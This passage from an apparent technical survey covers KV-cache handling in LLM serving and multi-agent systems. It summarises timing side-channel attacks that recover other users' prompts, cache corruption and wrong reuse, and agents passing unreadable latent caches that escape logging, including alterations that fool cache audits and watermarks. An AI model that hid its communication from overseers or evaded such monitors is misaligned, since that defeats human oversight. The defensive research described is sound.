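Here pₜ and p̃ₜ are the attention weights on token t with exact and compressed keys. If the weights on two tokens change from 3/4 and 1/4 to 1/2 each, TV is 1/4. The meter stores a summary of each key's rounding error, which takes 12.5% as much memory as a 16-bit key. On difficult retrieval tasks, using the meter to decide where to restore exact entries raised the score of a crude 8-bit format from 22.8 to 79.7.

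The meter works well at 8 bits, but at 1 or 2 bits its limit is too loose to be informative. It does not work for eviction or merging, which leave no separate key for each token to compare with the original. It measures changes in attention, and even a small change could matter if it affects a refusal.

Software that evicts cache entries could record which positions each head keeps. Wang and colleagues did this for every round and found that under SnapKV an average head kept only 11% to 22% of the prompt. An operator could use such a log to raise an alarm when a safety rule starts to disappear, before any user triggers the failure.

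A monitor that worked on a full cache should be retested under the compression settings it will be used with. The paired design of the keyword experiment suits this. *KVDiagnosis* likewise examines cases that a model gets right with the full cache and wrong after compression. The tests should use realistic prompt lengths, because the keyword gap appeared only with long filler. They should also cover several compression ratios, because leakage peaks at intermediate ratios. None of these experiments tested a probe on internal states under compression. Such a probe's accuracy could change even if it reads only the residual stream, since eviction alters what later tokens receive through attention.

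*When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) names the silent loss of evidence as the main risk of deploying eviction, and recommends falling back to a larger or full cache when necessary. Another option is to move entries to slower memory instead of deleting them, as ShadowKV does. This saves less memory overall and adds transfer time, but the entries can still be inspected and patched.

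## Sharing a cache between requests: leaks, wrong reuse and corruption

Serving software that moves cache entries to slower memory instead of deleting them can reuse them for later requests, including requests from other people. This saves a lot of computation, because many requests begin with the same system prompt. But response times can reveal that someone sent a particular text, the software can reuse entries computed with a different adapter, and one damaged entry can change the answers for everyone who reuses it.

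### How software finds a reusable prefix

The serving software vLLM divides the cache into blocks of typically 16 tokens. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, describe how it gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint that serves as the block's key in the lookup table. With H for the hash function and hᵢ for the hash of block i,

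hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tokens of block i, extra keys).

The extra keys can include the LoRA adapter, hashes of any images, and a salt (an optional value attached to a request). Each hash includes the one before it, so two blocks get the same hash only if all the text up to that point is the same, which is necessary for safe reuse.

When a request arrives, the scheduler looks up its blocks in order and reuses the cached ones until the first miss, and the model computes the rest. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiments, a system prompt of about 103 tokens filled six blocks and part of a seventh. Requests could reliably share only the first six, because the seventh also contained the start of each user's message.

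vLLM keeps a single physical copy of a shared block. A block table lists the physical blocks that each request uses, and several requests can point to the same one. vLLM never evicts a block while a request is using it, and afterwards evicts the least recently used blocks first, so a popular system prompt can stay cached indefinitely. SGLang stores prefixes in a tree instead of a table of hashes.

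Large services run a model on many machines, or workers, each with its own local cache. Systems such as LMCache or Mooncake add an external store that all the workers can use. When a worker doesn't find an entry in its local cache, software called a connector derives a key from the text and searches the store. A newly started worker can therefore load the cache for a prompt it has never processed.

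### What providers say about isolation and retention

OpenAI says in its documentation that its prompt cache stores keys and values, not tokens. For GPT-5.6 and later models, entries last at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher fee, and OpenAI may keep them longer. On some earlier models, the default is up to 24 hours, or up to an hour for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, a cache entry lasts five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher fee, and each use renews it. Under zero data retention, which excludes some models, Anthropic holds the keys, values and hashes in memory for that period, then promptly deletes them. Each model has a separate cache.

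OpenAI does not share prompt caches between organisations, and Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions. On Google Cloud, a cache for a Claude model belongs to one project. These boundaries do not separate the users of one customer's application from each other. To separate them, OpenAI suggests that developers assign each user a different cache key. Other services may offer less protection. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a commercial service whose documentation describes one cache for all customer accounts.

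### What a fast answer can reveal

A cache hit skips the prefill of the matching text, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the wait for a 10,000-token prompt on Mistral-7B was up to 14 times as long without the cache. Someone who submits a guess at another user's text and gets an unusually fast answer can infer that the text was already in the cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies that recovered text this way through ordinary access to a model, with success rates from 43% to 100% depending on the setting.

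An operator could add delays to hide the timing difference between cache hits and misses, but this would remove most of the benefit of caching. An attacker can average out random delays by repeating measurements, so hits would have to be nearly as slow as the slowest misses. Delays would also not help if an application showed users the number of cached tokens, which OpenAI reports to developers with each request.

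Giving each user a separate cache removes the signal between users and still allows reuse within a conversation. The resulting slowdown depends on how much text different users have in common. In one collection of ChatGPT conversations, Chu and colleagues measured a reuse rate of 7% within users and 25% between them. In another set of long chats, the rates were 31% and 9%. Isolation increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% on Llama-2-13B and by 8% to 39% on Llama-2-70B.

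Salts let an operator choose which requests can share a cache. vLLM includes the salt in the first block's hash, and each later block's hash depends on the one before it, so the salt affects them all. Requests can therefore share entries only if their salts match, even when their text is identical. The salt changes the lookup key but not the cached keys and values. vLLM does not use salts by default.

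#### Sharing only text that looks harmless

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV system treats every new block as private and shares it only after a background check finds nothing sensitive. Pattern rules first check for items such as email addresses. Llama-3.2-1B then checks for less obvious personal details, and the model that serves the users rechecks any case the small model classifies with low confidence. Fewer than 8% of requests need this last step. The checks don't delay answers, because they only control when other users can reuse a block.

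The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts containing personal data, but only about 50% accurate on longer prompts where sensitivity depended on context. DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on those. However, the larger model receives only the cases that the small one marks as uncertain, so it can't correct the small model's confident mistakes. Chu and colleagues estimate the chance of wrongly sharing a sensitive block by multiplying the miss rates of all three stages, which doesn't account for cases that skip the larger model.

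SafeKV also monitors shared blocks and makes a block private again if its use suggests probing. For each block it computes

reuse diversity = number of different users / number of hits.

The paper is inconsistent about what counts as suspicious. Its design section describes a high ratio on a block that previously had almost no other users, while its security analysis describes a low ratio. In tests, simulated attackers could not reliably distinguish cache hits from misses in over 94% of measurement periods.

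SafeKV's selective sharing recovered much of the speed lost to isolation. In multi-turn chats on Qwen3-235B, the wait for the first token was 50% longer with isolation than with full sharing, and 12% longer with SafeKV. On DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 118% and 34%. But when all requests began with the same system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, a simpler rule that shared only that prompt was slightly faster than SafeKV. An operator whose users' requests have little else in common may not need a privacy detector.

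Wu and colleagues' system, also called CachePrune but unrelated to the defence against planted instructions, works with smaller pieces of text. After the model has answered, a detector marks sensitive tokens, and the system stores passages from the remaining text. Later requests can reuse these passages at any position. To correct for the new context, the model recomputes about a quarter of the tokens in each reused passage.

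| Dataset | Share of cache reused | Time to first token, no sharing | Time to first token, CachePrune | Answer quality, no sharing | Answer quality, CachePrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | 83% | 797 ms | 273 ms | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| NarrativeQA | 56% | 1,675 ms | 705 ms | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| QMSum | 95% | 1,554 ms | 342 ms | 0.24 | 0.24 |

These results are close to a best case, because each test request differed from an earlier one only in its private details. On three collections of real conversations, CachePrune reused between 31% and 50% of the cache, even with the privacy filter off.

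Wu and colleagues report that an attacker who learned only which text was cached recovered none of the tokens marked as sensitive. This follows from the design, since the system never shares those tokens. The attacker recovered 2.2% of them exactly by guessing from the surrounding text. Sensitive tokens that the detector misses don't have this protection.

The test did not cover what the reused entries contain. The entries for a harmless passage may still carry a private detail that came before it, as with the surnames that Ikeda and colleagues recovered. CachePrune selects passages that attend mostly to themselves and recomputes the tokens that depend most on outside text, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it. SafeKV avoids this problem because its search stops at the first block that is private to another user, so anyone who gets a hit has already sent the same preceding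 text.

### When software reuses the wrong entries

Song and colleagues examined cases in which software mistakenly reuses a cache across versions of a model, which some operators do deliberately. vLLM's local cache distinguishes requests by adapter and salt, but the connector to a shared store may not receive that information. If two adapters process the same prompt, their entries can then end up with the same lookup key. One adapter then answers from entries that the other computed, and the software reports no error.

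The researchers checked the source code of three connectors for vLLM: LMCache, vLLM's own file-based store and the Mooncake integration. All three omitted the adapter, the version of the weights, their numerical precision and the salt. Runtime tests confirmed the failure in LMCache and the file-based store, and they also found it in SGLang. The vLLM tests used release 0.9.2, which is many releases old, so operators should test the version they run.

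The table shows how accuracy changed when a worker used entries from a differently configured worker. In the adapter and version tests, the researchers had trained the two sides to give opposite labels to positive and negative reviews.

| What differed | Task | Accuracy with correct entries | Accuracy with wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Short reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Adapter | Long reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
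| Weight version, 0.5B model | Short reviews | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version, 7B model | Short reviews | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Weight version, 32B model | Short reviews | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Weight precision, 7B model | Reviews | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Number format of the cache | Reasoning questions | 94% | 0% |

Real versions of a model rarely disagree this sharply. When a base model filled the cache for its instruction-tuned successor, the successor reused those entries on 18 of 20 prompts, but its accuracy was 94% with or without them. The adapter results fit Loos and Eberle's finding that a model can lose its fine-tuned behaviour when it runs on another version's cache. Using wrong entries for only the first 33 tokens lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%, and using them for more of the prompt did not lower it further.

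How often such mistakes happen depends on how a service assigns requests to workers. Song and colleagues ran four workers, two with full-precision weights and two with compressed ones. When the system balanced the load between them, 10% of requests received entries from the wrong kind of worker, but almost none did when it kept sending related requests to the same worker. A worker that starts during an update is at greatest risk because its local cache is empty. In one test, all 100 requests to such a worker loaded entries from the old version, and its accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% after the researchers fixed the keys.

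Omitting the salt also removes the isolation between users. An observer on a different machine could identify a salted user's prompt from response times, with 100% accuracy among ten candidates and 93% among 100. Heavy load on the store hid the timing difference. SGLang 0.5.20 separates salts and named adapters in its shared store. But it identifies an adapter by name and file path, so if an operator replaces the file under the same name, it keeps using the old adapter's entries.

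#### A contract for cache keys

Song and colleagues propose two rules for any shared store. For a text x and two configurations a and b:

1. If KV(x, a) ≠ KV(x, b), then Key(x, a) ≠ Key(x, b).
2. If a and b may not share entries, then Key(x, a) ≠ Key(x, b).

KV stands for the cached keys and values, and Key stands for the label the store files them under. The first rule prevents a model from using entries that its own configuration would not have produced. The second rule enforces isolation even when the entries would be identical.

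Adding an adapter number to the key isn't enough, because two workers may number the same adapter differently and would then never share its entries. In vLLM, one part looks up entries and another stores them, so both need the same information. The researchers therefore compute a hash from stable identifiers for the adapter, salt, weight version, weight precision and number format, and include it in the key. On SGLang, they identify an adapter by its contents, which also solves the problem of the replaced file.

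With these keys, the tested systems loaded no wrong entries and still reused the right ones. The average time to the first token changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs. The main drawback is the extra storage, because each configuration needs its own copy. For 12 prompts under four configurations, the stored data grew from 214 to 856 MB. When a fixed amount of memory could not hold all the copies, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

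The contract is also easy to test. A checker keeps the text fixed, changes one setting and compares the cached values. If they differ but the cache key is the same, the key is missing that setting. When the researchers deliberately left out a setting that controls the rotation of attention keys, the checker caught the omission. However, it can test only the settings someone has listed.

### Bugs that overwrite a shared block

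Even with correct cache keys, a request can read the wrong data if another request overwrites a block. Serving software allocates one large area of GPU memory and manages the blocks inside it, so a mistake in the block table can send a write to the wrong block without causing a crash. In *KVGUARD*, Cheong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 such bugs from the repair histories of vLLM and SGLang.

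In one bug, two requests shared a block containing "It is". The scheduler moved one request's write position back into that block, so the entry for that request's next word, "job", replaced the entry for "is". Every later request that reused the prefix read the wrong entry. In another bug, the software released a block that the prefix cache still listed, and a different user's text overwrote it. In a third, the software restored only some of the blocks it had moved to ordinary memory but marked all of them as ready. The model then read old data in place of the missing blocks.

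Standard memory-checking tools miss these errors because the address is always inside the allocated area. KVGuard, the checker that Cheong and colleagues built, keeps a small record for each block of which requests may read it, which may write to it, and which of its entries the model has filled. It uses these records to check five things:

1. Whether the software may allocate, share or release the block.
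2. Whether the request has access to every block listed in its table.
3. Whether the copy of the table in graphics memory matches the original.
4. Whether each lookup stays within the request's part of the table.
5. Whether the request may read or write the entry, and whether an entry it reads has been filled.

KVGuard detected all 29 known bugs and found eight new ones, with no false alarms. Most of the known bugs caused no visible symptom when reproduced, though one changed 30 of 64 answers.

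KVGuard's checks use memory equal to at most 0.11% of the cache. On Qwen2.5-14B, they increased the time per generated token by 3.0% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang. On a one-billion-parameter model, each token took up to 3.7 times as long with ordinary prompts and up to 10.8 times as long with long prompts, because a small model does little other work per token. Cheong and colleagues therefore recommend KVGuard for testing software before release, investigating failures and checking a small sample of live requests. It would not catch the wrong reuse that Song and colleagues describe, in which a request has permission to read a block that was properly filled but came from the wrong configuration.

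### Verifying a block before reuse

Hardware faults can also change a stored block. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such a fault by flipping a single bit in the cached values of a shared prefix. In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, 325 flips had no effect and 176 produced nonsense or endless repetition. The remaining 1,899 changed at least one answer but left the text readable.

The damage affected only requests that shared the damaged prefix. It did not fade over the next 100 requests, because the software never rewrites a finished block. An operator who watches average quality could easily miss it. But the study measured whether answers changed, not whether they got worse, and many of the changes were small differences in wording.

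Yamamoto and Matsuura propose hashing each block's keys and values once the block is full. This hash is separate from the one used for lookup, which covers the tokens. At every later cache hit, the software hashes the stored keys and values again and compares the result with the original hash. If they differ, it discards the block and the model recomputes it from the text.

The check caught all 120 flipped bits in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests. Almost any change alters a hash, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended. Throughput was 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference the researchers attribute to noise.

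The overhead could be much higher in ordinary deployments. The test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and graphics chip share memory. On most servers, the software would have to copy each block, about 2.25 MiB for this model, to the main processor before hashing it. An 8,000-token prefix would require copying about 1.1 GiB at every cache hit. Computing the hashes on the graphics chip would avoid the copying, but the researchers have not built this.

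The check would also miss a new fault in the short gap between verification and use. It only detects changes made after the software first hashed a block. At the next hit it would catch a stray write like the one that replaced "is", but an entry filed under the wrong adapter would pass every time. The stored hash belongs to one serving engine, so it doesn't cover a cache that one agent sends to another.

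Yamamoto and Matsuura offered the check to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet shown that an outsider can flip a bit in a chosen prefix block on real hardware. The check may be easier to justify as protection against accidental faults and bugs.

### When the change is deliberate

Steering, masking and learned replacement also change cached entries, so their effects can spread in the same ways. If an operator edits a shared system prompt's block in place to steer one conversation, every other request that uses the block reads the edited version until the software evicts the block.

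Editing a private copy of the cache can still affect other requests if the software later offers that copy for reuse. The copy's lookup key identifies the tokens and perhaps the adapter, but not the edit, so a later request with the same text and no steering could receive steered entries. The cache steering experiments described earlier ran outside a shared service and did not test for this problem.

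Reuse can also make a request miss an intervention it should have had. A cache hit skips prefill for the reused text, so any intervention that runs during prefill does not run on that text. For example, if the software takes a tool's output from a cache filled without a defence such as CounterSteer, the model reads the unprotected entries. Probes on the residual stream also miss reused tokens, because the model does not compute residual vectors for them. The operator would have to store the probe's score with the cached block or run a monitor that reads the cache.

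The contract proposed by Song and colleagues suggests treating the intervention as another setting and adding an identifier for its vector, strength, layers and positions to the cache key. Only blocks from the first edited token onwards need the identifier, because earlier blocks are identical to those in the ordinary cache. Each version of the intervention then needs its own storage. For Llama-3.1-8B, which uses 128 KiB per token, that would be about 1 GB for an 8,000-token prompt edited from the start.

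Integrity checks must account for authorised edits. If the software hashes a block before an edit and checks it afterwards, it will treat the edit as damage, discard the block and restore the original entries. The operator would wrongly believe the steering was still active. To prevent this, the software that makes the edit has to store a new hash.

Overwriting cached entries can change what a model generates without changing the visible prompt. A reviewer who replays the logged text fills a fresh cache, and so may get a different answer. To explain the original answer, the log must also record the identifiers of the blocks used, their hashes and any interventions applied to them. If the operator has kept the original entries, a reviewer can compare them with recomputed ones, but must allow for rounding. Recomputing an untouched block on a GPU can give slightly different numbers, and therefore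 a completely different hash.

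## Agents that pass caches to each other instead of text

A multi-agent system splits a task between several agents, each a language model with its own role, such as planner or critic. Agents normally exchange text. One writes a message token by token, and the next runs prefill on it. If both agents are copies of the same model, the second can continue from the first one's cache instead. This saves time, but the cache can contain reasoning that no agent wrote down, so the logs no longer record what passed between them.

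### From one copy of a model to another

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed text from every step except the final answer. In their system, LatentMAS, an agent reads its instructions and the question, then takes up to 80 reasoning steps without choosing any words. At each step, the software takes the vector h from the last layer, which the model would normally convert into scores for the next word, and feeds it back in as the next input:

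e = h W_a, where W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

Here W_in holds the input vectors of all tokens, and W_out converts the last layer's vectors into word scores. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. Multiplying h by W_a produces a vector similar to the inputs the first layer normally receives.

These steps leave keys and values in the cache, as ordinary tokens do. The software then places the whole cache in front of the next agent's own entries at every layer. Positions must also be consistent across the joined caches. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which describes a related system, treats the joined entries as one continuous sequence and requires both agents to have the same weights and position encoding.

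Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS has up to 14.6% higher accuracy than their baselines, uses 71% to 84% fewer output tokens, and answers four times as fast. The reduction in tokens is largest when compared with a team that communicates in text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a text team of Qwen3-4B agents used 2,420 tokens and LatentMAS used 581, but a single agent used only 724. Accuracy was 96.4% for the text team, 98.6% for LatentMAS and 95.4% for the single agent.

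Zou and colleagues also prove that the transfer is lossless, meaning that the next agent produces the same output as if it had processed the earlier agent's inputs and reasoning vectors itself. This is because later tokens are affected by earlier ones only through the cache. The proof does not guarantee that the cache contains anything useful.

### Translating a cache for a different model

Two different models cannot share a cache directly, because their layers differ in number and size and represent information differently. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) therefore trains a module that projects the sender's cache entries into the receiver's format and blends them into the receiver's cache. It reports that this is more accurate and efficient than exchanging text.

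*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the receiver has not seen the question. In the first experiment, one copy of Qwen3-4B sent its cache to another, with some of the key-value heads deleted. A receiver that could read the question scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only 10 of the 288 heads intact, compared with 91.7% with all of them. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 heads intact. A receiver that has the question barely needs the cache, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that the cache gave it any information.

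Their translator undoes the rotation of the sender's keys, passes each head's keys and values through small networks, and applies the receiver's rotation. They first trained it to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed, then to help the receiver produce good answers. When Qwen3-8B sent its translated cache to Qwen3-4B, the receiver scored 91.4% on GSM8K and 81.6% on MATH-500 without being given the questions. When the receiver was given the questions and text messages instead of a cache, it scored 89.4% and 63.2% and needed about five times as much computation.

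Part of this advantage probably comes from the translator having been trained on the benchmarks' training questions, since the text system had no such training. On MMLU-Redux and MedQA, which the translator was not trained on, text did better in 11 of 12 comparisons when the receiver could see the question. Each pair of models also needs its own translator.

### Does the receiver use what the sender knew?

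A system can improve when agents exchange caches even if the receiver learns nothing from their contents. To test for this, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave receivers the cache of a different example. Such a cache is just as well formed, so if accuracy stays the same, the gain did not come from what the sender had worked out about this example. The total effect then splits into two parts:

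own cache − zeros = (own cache − other example's cache) + (other example's cache − zeros)

The first part is specific to the example, and the second is generic. On MedQA's medical exam questions, replacing LatentMAS's cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another example's cache lowered the score by only 0.4. The generic part was therefore 14.3 points.

#### When only the sender has the facts

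The audit covered LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache. In the first test, the sender's prompt contained four made-up facts, each stating, for example, that an invented name keeps an invented word. The receiver's prompt contained only a question about these facts, with four possible answers. As a further control, the sender's prompt sometimes contained facts of the same form that could not be used to answer the question.

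The table gives the share of correct answers over 1,500 trials for each entry, always with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache for this example | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Cache for another example | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Cache with irrelevant facts | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Cache of zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
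| The facts as text in its own prompt | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts, scoring 100% whether they were in lists or short paragraphs. When given another example's cache, the receiver scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it answered from the facts in that cache, and about 64% of its answers were correct for the other example. LatentMAS also scored at least 99.6% on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4, and about 85% on Mistral-Nemo-12B. On Llama-3.2-3B, the receiver could not use the cache at all.

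KVComm sent 11 of the 36 layers and delivered about a tenth as much as LatentMAS. Even that result may overstate KVComm's performance, since Cheng and colleagues chose the layers using examples of the same task.

Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer of the facts. This result covers only one released translator, which its designers trained for models that both read the same input. Cache-to-Cache failed similarly when Chen and colleagues hid the question from the receiver, scoring at most 3% on MATH-500.

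#### When the receiver could solve the problem alone

The second test used ordinary benchmarks with LatentMAS. Each percentage covers 2,500 answers.

| Model and benchmark | Cache for this example | Cache for another example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 89.2% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | +0.4 |
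| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.0% | −0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, GSM8K | 79.2% | 80.3% | −1.1 |

Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is small rather than just fail to find one. In all seven Qwen tests, the example-specific part was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues report over a team of agents that communicate in text. The Mistral results showed no advantage but were too uncertain to pass the equivalence test.

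The generic part is harder to interpret because sending a cache of zeros is different from sending no message. A token with a zero key still takes up attention, and LatentMAS's score of 1.8% with zeros, far below guessing, suggests that zeros damage the receiver. Some of the 14.3 generic points on MedQA may therefore come from avoiding this damage rather than from any help the cache provides.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) avoided this problem by using no message as the baseline. On the harder MATH-500, LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points. A message from another example raised it by 8.3 points, so the remaining 6.7 were specific to the example. On GSM8K, another example's message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content added back 5.2, for a net loss of 1.0. Both of these effects reversed sign in Qwen3-8B. The GSM8K tests used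 only 60 to 100 questions, so Cheng and colleagues' smaller estimates there are more reliable. But the MATH-500 result is a reason not to extend their null result to problems that are difficult for the receiver.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) adds another control, in which the receiver revises its answer without any message, since a second attempt can help on its own. *Draft-KV* (2026) also adds a control, averaging the translated caches of messages about other questions to measure what a translator contributes by itself.

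### Messages that nobody can read

A person or a guard model can read a text message before the next agent acts on it, and an operator can log the message for later. With LatentMAS, there is no text to read until the last agent answers. An operator can save the caches, or recompute them from the saved inputs, but still has to interpret them.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, tried to check a cache against what its sender says in public. They trained a small transformer to answer factual questions from a compressed copy of four layers. For a given public statement, the software derives the answers a truthful cache should support and computes

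Γ = (1/k) Σ log p(expected answer to question i | compressed cache).

With k = 16 questions, a low Γ means the cache and the statement are inconsistent. The alarm threshold comes from honest messages, so the false-alarm rate holds only for traffic that resembles them.

In a simulated exchange between Qwen3-4B agents, some caches were replaced with ones that differed in a single private fact. The reader caught 93.1% of these replacements at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 83.9% at 1%. A simpler attention probe caught 97.9% and 92.8% at the same two rates. Comparing only the text caught none.

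This kind of audit requires knowing in advance which questions to ask and which answers are possible. It can check whether a cache supports a stated fact, but it would not reveal a plan that nobody thought to ask about.

The audit also fails against changes designed to avoid it. Alterations only 1% as large as the cache both passed the audit and made the receiver give a chosen wrong answer in about 70% of cases. Any audit of a compressed cache has a blind spot, because different caches can compress to the same values. For example, an auditor that reads only the average of two numbers cannot distinguish 3 and 5 from 1 and 7, although the receiver sees both numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend combining such audits with checks on the transfer itself.

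### Unreliable agents over cache and text

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) compares passing text with passing caches when one agent cannot be trusted. Several specialists each hold part of the evidence, and a coordinator has to combine it. In the text version, the coordinator receives a short statement from each specialist. In the cache version, it receives each specialist's full cache, and the statement serves only for checking.

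When the specialists were reliable, the cache version did better than the text version. On 65 questions from HiddenBench, Qwen3-4B gave the exact answer 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% with text, although a gap that size could be chance. On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, the figures were 45.0% and 24.4%. The comparison gives caches an advantage, because a full cache covers everything a specialist read, while the text statement is only a short summary. The cache version had to send 279 MB for each HiddenBench question.

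The researchers then made one specialist per question unreliable, either by having it argue for a false answer or by altering the reasoning entries in the cache it sent. The text column shows a comparable alteration of the visible statements.

| Unreliable specialist | Exact answers, cache | Exact answers, text |
|---|---|---|
| None, same run | 32.3% | not reported |
| Argues for a false answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
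| Random corruption | 0.0% | 29.2% |
| Greatly enlarged values | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Reversed values | 35.4% | 27.7% |

One corrupted cache could ruin the coordinator's answer even though the other specialists were honest. The text column is less informative because all four of its scores are above the 23.1% that the text system reached with reliable specialists. This suggests either that the prompts differed in some other way or that 65 questions are too few. The results most clearly show that caches add a way to fail that text does not have. It is less clear that a lie is more persuasive in a cache.

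#### Which checks worked

A verifier that read only the statements rejected 33 of 65 lying specialists but also 89 of 188 honest ones, and it could not detect corruption in the caches. A check for unusually large values caught every randomly corrupted or enlarged cache without rejecting an honest one, and dropping those caches restored accuracy. But it caught none of the caches that were altered while keeping their values at normal magnitudes. The most damaging of these alterations lowered the share of exact answers to 7.7%, though it required full access to the coordinator's model.

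Brito and Baquero therefore used a signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code over its identity, the session, the model, the visible statement and the cache. Unlike the integrity hashes in serving software, this code can accompany a cache from one agent to another. In a replay of earlier runs, signature checks accepted all 774 honest transfers and rejected all 295 altered ones. The replay used stored descriptions of the caches because the original runs had not kept the full data, but separate small tests confirmed that changing a single value invalidates the signature.

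A signature shows who sent a cache and that it arrived unchanged, but an unreliable specialist can still sign a misleading cache and pass the check.

### Limiting what a cache reveals

A cache can also tell the receiver too much. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a transformation that each agent applies to its cache before sending it. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the sender's private inputs from the result. With L_rec for the decoder's error and L_task for the error on the shared task, the decoder minimises L_rec while the transformation minimises

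L_task − β L_rec,

where β sets how much privacy counts. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on the privacy term, which contradicts its description of the method.) Training alternates between the two, so the transformation has to keep up with an improving decoder.

The table gives results for four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of tasks that involve private details. All scores run from 0 to 1.

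| Method | Successful reconstruction | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected cache | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| Privacy training on the agents' behaviour | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Added noise | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, each link trained separately | 0.259 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, all links trained together | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

LCGuard removed most of the leakage while reducing accuracy only slightly, whereas noise damaged both useful and private information. Training all links together helped because an observer can combine hints from several caches.

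About a fifth of reconstructions still succeeded, and a stronger decoder than those tested might do better. The method also assumes that all agents have the same architecture. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported reconstruction and helpfulness scores of all five methods are identical on two benchmarks, so these numbers need checking.

Privacy and oversight conflict when agents share caches. Wang and colleagues' auditor could read a sender's private value from an unprotected cache with 99.3% accuracy. A transformation that hides such values from an attacker would probably hide them from an auditor too, unless the operator inspects the cache before the transformation.

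### A watermark in the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, hide a signal in the numbers themselves. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 components of the keys and of the values. The sender adds a small amount α to each selected number or subtracts it, following a secret pattern of signs σ:

v′ = v + ασ, where σ is +1 or −1.

The verifier multiplies by the same signs, which gives vσ + α. Over many positions and heads, vσ averages to nearly zero, leaving α. Without the key, statistical tests found at most 3 of the 16 marked components on average, compared with 2 by guessing. The watermark had no clear effect on accuracy on four benchmarks.

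The verifier accepts a cache if its overall score exceeds 0.01. In a LatentMAS pipeline of four agents, all 1,500 unaltered transfers passed, with an average score of 0.307, and no wrong key scored above 0.007. Beheshti and Xu also report "100% detection" for all 1,500 altered transfers, which means that the verifier still found the watermark in every altered cache and would have accepted them all as genuine under the 0.01 threshold.

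A different threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold on the overall score that rejects one harmful alteration also rejects harmless storage in 8-bit numbers. The alteration cut the system's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4% and left the score at 0.302, while 8-bit storage gave a lower score of 0.296.

The scores for individual layers are more sensitive. When the researchers altered the values in 17 layers, exactly those layers' scores dropped, in one case from 0.363 to 0.329. But they averaged over 500 runs and compared each altered cache with its own original, which a verifier would not have in practice.

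With a watermark key tied to the question, the verifier accepted only 1 of 500 caches replayed from another question. The watermark also helped detect agents that ignored their input, because the first agent's watermark normally survives down the chain. When a later agent discarded what it had received, the verifier found the first agent's watermark in at most 5 of 500 cases. An agent that keeps its input and adds misleading content of its own would still pass.

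Eviction and sliding windows disturb the positions the pattern depends on and cause false alarms. Speed is another obstacle, since marking a cache of only 14 tokens took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154. Beheshti and Xu say both times grow in proportion to length, which would mean about 16 and 11 seconds for 1,000 tokens. They expect better code to be much faster.

### Speed or a readable record

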